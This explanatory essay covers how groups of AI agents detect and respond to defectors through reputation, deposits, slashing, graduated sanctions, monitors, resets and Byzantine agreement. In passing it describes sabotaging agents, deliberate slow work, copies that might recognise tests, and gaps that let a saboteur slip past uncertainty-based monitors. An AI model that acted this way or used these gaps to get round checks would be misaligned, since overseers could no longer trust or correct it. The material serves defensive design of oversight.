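The right choice depends on what caused the defection. If an outsider planted instructions in an agent's memory, a clean copy without that memory solves the immediate problem, and the group has no reason to hold the old record against it. If the model's training caused the defection, the group should expect the copy to defect too.

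Reviewers can test whether the model or its memory caused a defection by putting fresh copies in the same situation without the old memory. Suppose they initially consider both causes equally likely, and expect each copy to defect 80 percent of the time if the model is the cause and 2 percent of the time if the memory is. If three copies all behave well, the probability that the model is the cause falls to about 0.8 percent, assuming they defect independently. The conclusion would be much weaker if the copies recognised the test.

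Pooling records across copies also provides evidence faster. In the earlier example, a fixed review needed 49 tasks to tell a member that fails 30 percent of the time from one that fails 10 percent. If 49 copies do one task each, reviewers have that many results after one round. But if all the copies rely on the same faulty data source, those results may provide little more evidence than a single result.

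An identifier that names the model and operator as well as the instance would let reviewers compare these explanations. But an operator could register the same model under several names, so the group would still need someone to certify operators.

### Reputation compared with expulsion

A group that uses reputation can respond sooner because a mistake usually does less harm. It can give a member slightly less work after one bad report, whereas the sequential test described earlier took about 25 tasks on average to decide about a defector. However, a long good record can delay the response. If a member has a net tally of 200 good downloads and then serves only fakes, it takes 200 fakes to bring the tally down to zero. Counting only recent ratings, as eBay did, shortens the delay but lets a defector clear its record by waiting.

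Lowering a member's score also reduces the harm it can do without stopping it. That may be enough for a free-rider, but a saboteur that can destroy the group's work in one act needs only one more opportunity. If the group has strong evidence against such a member, it should remove that member's access immediately.

Wrongful expulsion can do a member much more harm than a false label. In the donation game, Dan lost 5 on average from a false label under public MILD or STERN. If he could otherwise expect to give help 20 more times and receive it 20 more times, he would lose 80 from wrongful expulsion. When opinions are private, the advantage of labels over expulsion is less certain, because one false label can lead to many others.

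A member with a bad reputation can recover only if others still give it opportunities. Suppose five members have an EigenTrust score of zero and all can answer every request. Each receives 2 percent of requests, or one in 50 on average. An expelled member receives none unless the group readmits it.

If members can easily rejoin under new names, a member whose score is lower than a newcomer's has a reason to do so. EigenTrust removes that reason by giving newcomers a score of zero, the lowest possible. But this means that such a group can't treat a known defector any worse than an honest newcomer.

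## Fines, deposits, repair and designs that tolerate defectors

A new member has little reputation to lose, so the group can ask for a deposit on entry and keep it if a review flags the member.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a member can gain g by defecting once and forfeits a deposit D if the next review flags it. If it cooperates, it loses αD on average, because the review has a false-positive rate of α. If it defects, it gains g and loses (1 − β)D on average, where β is the miss rate. Cooperation is at least as good when

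−αD ≥ g − (1 − β)D, that is, when D ≥ g / (1 − α − β)

With g = 10, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the smallest sufficient deposit is 15.4. A healthy member then loses an average of 0.77 per review, and would rather leave if it gains less than that from membership between reviews.

Suppose membership is worth 1 per round and the group reviews everyone each round. At these error rates, a deposit can deter gains of up to 13. A deposit large enough to deter bigger gains would leave healthy members better off outside the group. Under the same conditions, the threat of expulsion deterred gains of only up to 6.3. A deposit also works in the last round, when a member loses nothing by being expelled, if the group holds the deposit until after the final review.

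The table shows how the error rates affect a deposit that deters a gain of 10:

| False-positive rate | Miss rate | Smallest deposit | Healthy member's average loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 14.5 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 30% | 15.4 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 30% | 16.7 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 50% | 20.4 | 0.20 |

False positives barely change the size of the deposit, but they largely determine how much healthy members pay. If these members can afford the larger deposit, a lenient review with a large deposit is therefore cheaper for them than a strict review with a smaller one.

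The group can compensate healthy members by paying everyone a fixed 0.77 per round. Sharing forfeited deposits among the other members would be riskier, because they would then gain from false accusations.

A deposit doesn't deter a saboteur that is willing to lose it. If destroying the group's work is worth 50 to the saboteur, a deposit of 15.4 is too small. Deterring it would take a deposit of 77, and healthy members would then lose 3.85 per review. An outsider that wants the damage done could also supply the saboteur's deposit.

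### Stakes for AI agents

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a system of deposits for AI agents that belong to different owners. The agents lock up stakes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and lose part of their stake if a check catches them defecting. The stake is large enough when

probability of detection × stake × share forfeited > gain from defecting

The system has three types of check. The first compares a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data, with an expected value. In the second, three agents do the same task, and the system accepts a result if two of them agree. The third is human review. Ruan and Zhang give these detection probabilities, in percent:

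| What the agent does | Hash | Repeated task | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a different output | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Keeps the format but changes the meaning | about 0 | 33–67 | 70–90 |
| Manipulates the use of computing resources | about 0 | about 0 | 20–40 |
| Works slowly on purpose | about 0 | 67 | over 90 |

They cite no measurements for these figures. They also assume that 12 percent of agents would join a conspiracy and say the parameters behind this number are not empirical.

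If one honest checker has a 50 percent chance of noticing a subtle change of meaning, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one of three independent checkers notices it. Allowing for conspiracies among the checkers lowers this to 80.5 percent. An agent that is caught forfeits a third of its stake, so the stake has to be about 3.76 times what the agent could gain, or $376,000 for a task where it could steal $100,000.

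This calculation seems too optimistic because it counts the manipulation as detected if one honest checker notices, but the system accepts a result that two of the three checkers approve. If two must notice, the probability of detection drops to about 41 percent and the stake rises to about 7.4 times the gain. The original figure would be right if one objection were enough to trigger a further review.

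Ruan and Zhang consider checkers that make the same mistakes. If the checkers' judgements are perfectly correlated, which may be nearly true of copies of one model, detection falls to 48 percent and the stake rises to $631,000. Using five checkers instead of three raises detection to 93 percent if they are independent, but requires 1.67 times as much repeated work.

The condition also leaves out false positives. Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up $376,000 for a day costs an honest agent about $103 at 10 percent annual interest. If the checks flagged 5 percent of honest work, the agent would also lose about $6,200 per task in wrongful forfeits. Few honest agents would accept such a task unless it paid very well.

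The paper acknowledges that no stake deters an attack that the checks can't detect, such as some manipulation of computing resources, and that the stakes in its prototype deter only attacks that would gain about 10 cents or less. It describes experiments with up to 1,000 agents but reports no results from them.

### Ethereum's validators

The Ethereum blockchain, which switched to deposits in 2022, has a longer record. Its validators, the computers that propose and approve new blocks of transactions, each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks or votes is "slashed", meaning it loses part of its deposit and has to leave. A validator that is only offline loses much less.

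A validator forfeits more when more validators commit such offences at around the same time. Besides a small immediate penalty, it loses a percentage of its deposit equal to three times the percentage of all deposits held by validators slashed within about 36 days. If those validators hold 0.01 percent of all deposits, a validator with 32 ether loses about 0.01 ether this way. At 1 percent it loses 0.96 ether, and at a third or more it loses its whole deposit.

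One faulty validator can do little harm, but validators with a third of the deposits can stop the network from finalising transactions. Large simultaneous failures are also more likely to be attacks. They could also come from a bug in software that many honest validators use, however, and the rule would punish those validators just as severely. That risk gives operators a reason to choose software that few others run.

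By late 2025, Ethereum had slashed roughly 500 validators out of more than a million. Where operators have explained what happened, the usual cause was a mistake, such as running the same validator on two machines to keep a backup ready. In September 2025, for example, 39 validators lost part of their deposits after similar errors.

Slashing is therefore rare, but a large share of it seems to fall on healthy members. Two conflicting signatures are almost perfect evidence that someone used the validator's key twice, but the ledger doesn't record why, so nobody can calculate from it exactly how often Ethereum has punished honest mistakes. Ethereum limits the harm by keeping the penalty for an isolated mistake small, although the validator still loses its place.

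### Penalties that start small

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, recommended graduated sanctions (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024, *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*).

Such sanctions help when records contain errors. Suppose a member is fined 1 for the first flag, 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. Over ten reviews with the error rates above, a member that always defects pays 29 on average, and a healthy member pays 0.61. With a flat fine of 4.15 per flag, the defector would still pay 29 on average, but the healthy member would pay 2.1.

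Graduated sanctions penalise a first offence lightly, so they are a poor defence against a saboteur or a member that is about to leave. A defector that needs only one opportunity receives a penalty of 1 instead of 4.15.

In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues compared three types of suspension in a simulated survival game. Ninety agents fought through up to 60 levels, each with a stronger enemy, and shared out weapons, shields and potions after each victory. An agent that skipped a fight it had a duty to join could lose access to this equipment for some number of levels. Suspension kept equipment from agents that would waste it, but also weakened members the group might need later.

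When all suspensions were the same length, groups survived longest with suspensions of four levels. Suspensions of seven levels or more were about as bad as no suspensions. In a second version, the elected leader shortened suspensions for weak agents and lengthened them for strong ones. In the third, each new offence added one level, up to a maximum.

All three versions did equally well at the best suspension length. The graduated version did better when the maximum was set too high, and the second version did better when suspensions started too short. Graduated sanctions therefore help in this game mainly because the group doesn't need to know the right maximum. Blackledge and colleagues suggest that agents never reached the longer suspensions because they would first have to serve suspensions of one, two, three and four levels. The agents followed fixed strategies and never spread false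 gossip, so the simulation can't show how people or learning agents would respond.

Starting gently may also prevent feuds. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that when high contributors punished too readily, groups tended to end up punishing and retaliating. When high contributors were more patient, even groups that cooperated poorly at first did well.

### Hearing the member's side

Graduated sanctions often come with a hearing, where the accused member and its accusers explain what they did and try to settle the dispute. Such hearings are part of restorative justice. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues tested restorative justice with 288 students in groups of four.

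The students collected tokens from a shared field. Tokens grew back next to other tokens, so a group that harvested too fast destroyed its own supply. At certain stages, the students could chat and give up one token to take two from another player. Half of the groups were also advised to use the chat to discuss whether and why to use penalties, let both sides explain any penalty or offence, and try to resolve disputes politely.

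While chat was available, the median group with guidance collected 398 tokens per round after subtracting penalties, compared with 348 without guidance. The difference was largest among groups that had started with penalties but no chat, where the median was 421 tokens with guidance and 352 without. Groups kept performing as well after both chat and penalties ended, which is encouraging because cooperation in the Brown University experiment collapsed when the threat of expulsion ended.

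About half of the guided groups set up a system of penalties, compared with 14 percent of the others, so the guidance did more than make groups more lenient. The groups that did best had agreed to punish offenders jointly, but they chose this system themselves, so they may have been more cooperative anyway.

Since the guidance combined several instructions, the experiment can't show how much the hearings contributed. The prompt to discuss penalties may have been enough on its own. Players could also see how much each of them harvested, so the hearings had few factual errors to correct. Hearings could be more valuable when records are less reliable, because the accused may know about a lost contribution or a faulty tool. But a defector can invent such an excuse, so reviewers need a way to check it.

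### Acting on a probability

A review that labels each member "healthy" or "defector" discards the probability behind the label. With a cutoff at 50 percent, a member with a 51 percent chance of being a defector gets the same penalty as one with a 99 percent chance, while a member at 49 percent gets none. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose using the probability itself.

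Their system, SWARM, judges interactions between agents. It combines signs such as progress on the task, the amount of rework and rejections by checkers into a score v between −1 and 1. It then converts the score into a probability p that the interaction is beneficial:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A score of 0.2 gives a p of about 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance of harm. If a harmful interaction would do 2 units of damage to others, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and an agent that has to bear 30 percent of it pays 0.24. With a p of 0.9, the agent would pay 0.06. A small change in the evidence always leads to a small change in the charge.

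This removes the advantage of staying just within a threshold. In one simulated scenario, three of the eight agents stayed just within the threshold. The average probability of harm among accepted interactions was 35 percent, compared with 30 percent in the baseline scenario, which had a different mix of agents.

However, charging agents for harm didn't reduce it. When the researchers raised the agents' share of expected harm from zero to 100 percent, the average probability of harm stayed at 31.5 percent, and the group's total payoff fell from 262 to −68. The agents followed scripts and couldn't respond to the charge, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would deter agents that learn. In a companion experiment that combined the full charge with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions, the probability of harm fell by 34 percent, and the total payoff rose by 137 percent.

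Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut the total payoff by 40 percent without making interactions safer than in the baseline. But the strict scenario also had different payoffs and two extra agents, one opportunistic and one adversarial, which biases the comparison against the rules. Their tests of individual rules are more informative. Freezing agents at a stricter threshold, for instance, lowered the probability of harm from 33 to 30 percent but reduced the total payoff by about a quarter.

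The researchers acknowledge that they haven't calibrated p against human judgements. If only 40 percent of interactions with a p of 0.6 are beneficial, the charges will be too low.

Groups can also use the probability that a member is a defector to decide what it may do, for example by applying the expulsion rule to each task separately. A member with a 10 percent chance of being a defector should keep a task if a defector could do less than nine times as much harm there as a healthy member would do good. It might continue to write documentation but lose the right to delete the database. This protects the group from a saboteur that ignores charges, while a healthy member loses only part of its work.

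### Pausing, resetting and correcting

An agent that has made an honest error or been taken over needs repair, and the quickest step is to pause it. AgentCity's design freezes an agent if its behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern, if it uses tools more than 40 times in one task, or if a task generates more than 120 messages. A person then decides whether the agent may continue.

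If healthy behaviour follows a normal distribution and only deviations in one direction count, a check that freezes agents more than two standard deviations from the mean will freeze a healthy agent 2.3 percent of the time. With 100 agents and 20 independent checks each, people would have to review about 46 wrongful freezes. A wrongful freeze only wastes time, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

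A reset goes further by discarding some of the agents' recent work or memory. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested this in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In one of their games, each agent held part of the information needed to solve a mystery, and any agent could end the game by giving a final answer, even if it was unsure. A monitor used an agent's uncertainty about its next action to predict whether the group would fail. If failure seemed likely, the system reset the agents' communication so they could try again.

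Performance improved by up to 17.4 percent in this game, 2.5 percent in code generation and 20 percent in a simulation where agents shared a resource they could exhaust. The "rogue" agents were mostly confused rather than hostile, so the results support using resets to correct honest mistakes. A saboteur that is certain about its next action might not trigger the monitor.

Resets help only if the second attempt is likely to go better. Suppose 30 percent of runs fail, and a monitor resets 60 percent of those along with 10 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. If every reset run has a 70 percent chance of success, the overall success rate rises from 70 to about 80 percent. If the failures come from a defector that remains after the reset, the second attempt fails too.

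Restoring a clean copy doesn't help either if the model learned its divergent objective in training. The developer then has to correct the model itself, for example by retraining it, and check that the correction worked. If the model still defected in 1 percent of relevant situations, the developer would need about 300 independent tests in such situations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one defection.

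### Agreement without identifying the defector

All the responses so far require the group to know or suspect which member is at fault. Some designs instead limit what any small number of members can do.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how members can agree on a plan when some of them may lie. Suppose A tells B and C whether to go ahead. B hears "go" from A, but C tells B that A said "stop". Either A gave conflicting orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which.

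A fourth member, D, solves the problem if there is only one defector. Each of B, C and D tells the other two what it heard from A, then follows the majority. If A is healthy and C lies, B hears "go" from A and D and "stop" from C, so it goes ahead, and so does D. If A is the defector and gives conflicting orders, B, C and D all have the same three reports and make the same choice.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f members that may do anything. Part of the reason is that f members may never reply, so the group must be able to act on the other 2f + 1 replies. Up to f of those may come from defectors, since the missing replies may belong to healthy members whose messages are late. That still leaves at least f + 1 healthy replies, a majority. Signed messages reduce the number of members needed if messages always arrive on time, but not if delays can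 be arbitrarily long.

Tolerating defectors requires redundancy. A group needs four members to tolerate one defector and 31 to tolerate ten. If every member sends a message to every other, one round takes 12 messages in a group of four and 930 in a group of 31.

The same reasoning helps with the vetoes discussed earlier, which let a defector block its own removal. Requiring at least f + 1 approvals for an action prevents defectors from carrying it out alone, and requiring no more than 2f + 1 prevents them from blocking it by refusing. A group of four with at most one defector could therefore require two or three approvals before anyone deletes shared files.

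Agreement does not guarantee a good decision, though, and it works best when healthy members should give identical answers. Two sound programs may share no code, so a group would have to compare something narrower, such as whether they pass the same tests.

### Medians in place of means

When members report numbers, the group can often limit a defector's influence by using the median, the middle value, instead of the mean. Suppose five members estimate how many days a project will take:

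| Estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 (all healthy) | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 1,000 (one defector) | 209.2 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 12, 1,000, 1,000 (two defectors) | 406.6 | 12 |
| 10, 11, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 (three defectors) | 604.2 | 1,000 |

One defector can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the healthy estimates as long as defectors are a minority. Defectors can still move the median within that range. If the three healthy estimates are 10, 11 and 30, two defectors can make the median 30 by reporting anything higher.

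The median also ignores how far an honest outlier is from the rest. If the member that estimated 30 is the only one that knows about a serious problem, the group will miss it, much as the filters in federated learning rejected honest clients with unusual data.

### When copies fail together

Redundancy helps most when members fail independently. Suppose each member gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and wrong answers always match. A majority vote among three independent members is then wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time.

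Now suppose that in 30 percent of cases all the members reason identically, and so are all right or all wrong. A majority of five is then wrong 3.6 percent of the time. Adding more members can't bring the figure below 3 percent, because in those cases the group is only as reliable as one member.

A design that tolerates ten defectors offers no protection if 31 members are copies of one AI model and a training flaw makes them all defect in the same situation. Using different models helps, but models trained on similar data may still share mistakes.

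Defectors can also accumulate in a group that tolerates them without repairing them. If an outsider takes over 1 percent of the remaining healthy members each day, it will control about a third of the group after 40 days. Restoring every member from a clean copy every ten days, on staggered dates, would keep the average share at about 5 percent. The group would not need to know which members the outsider had taken over, but the copies would have to be free of the weakness that let it in.
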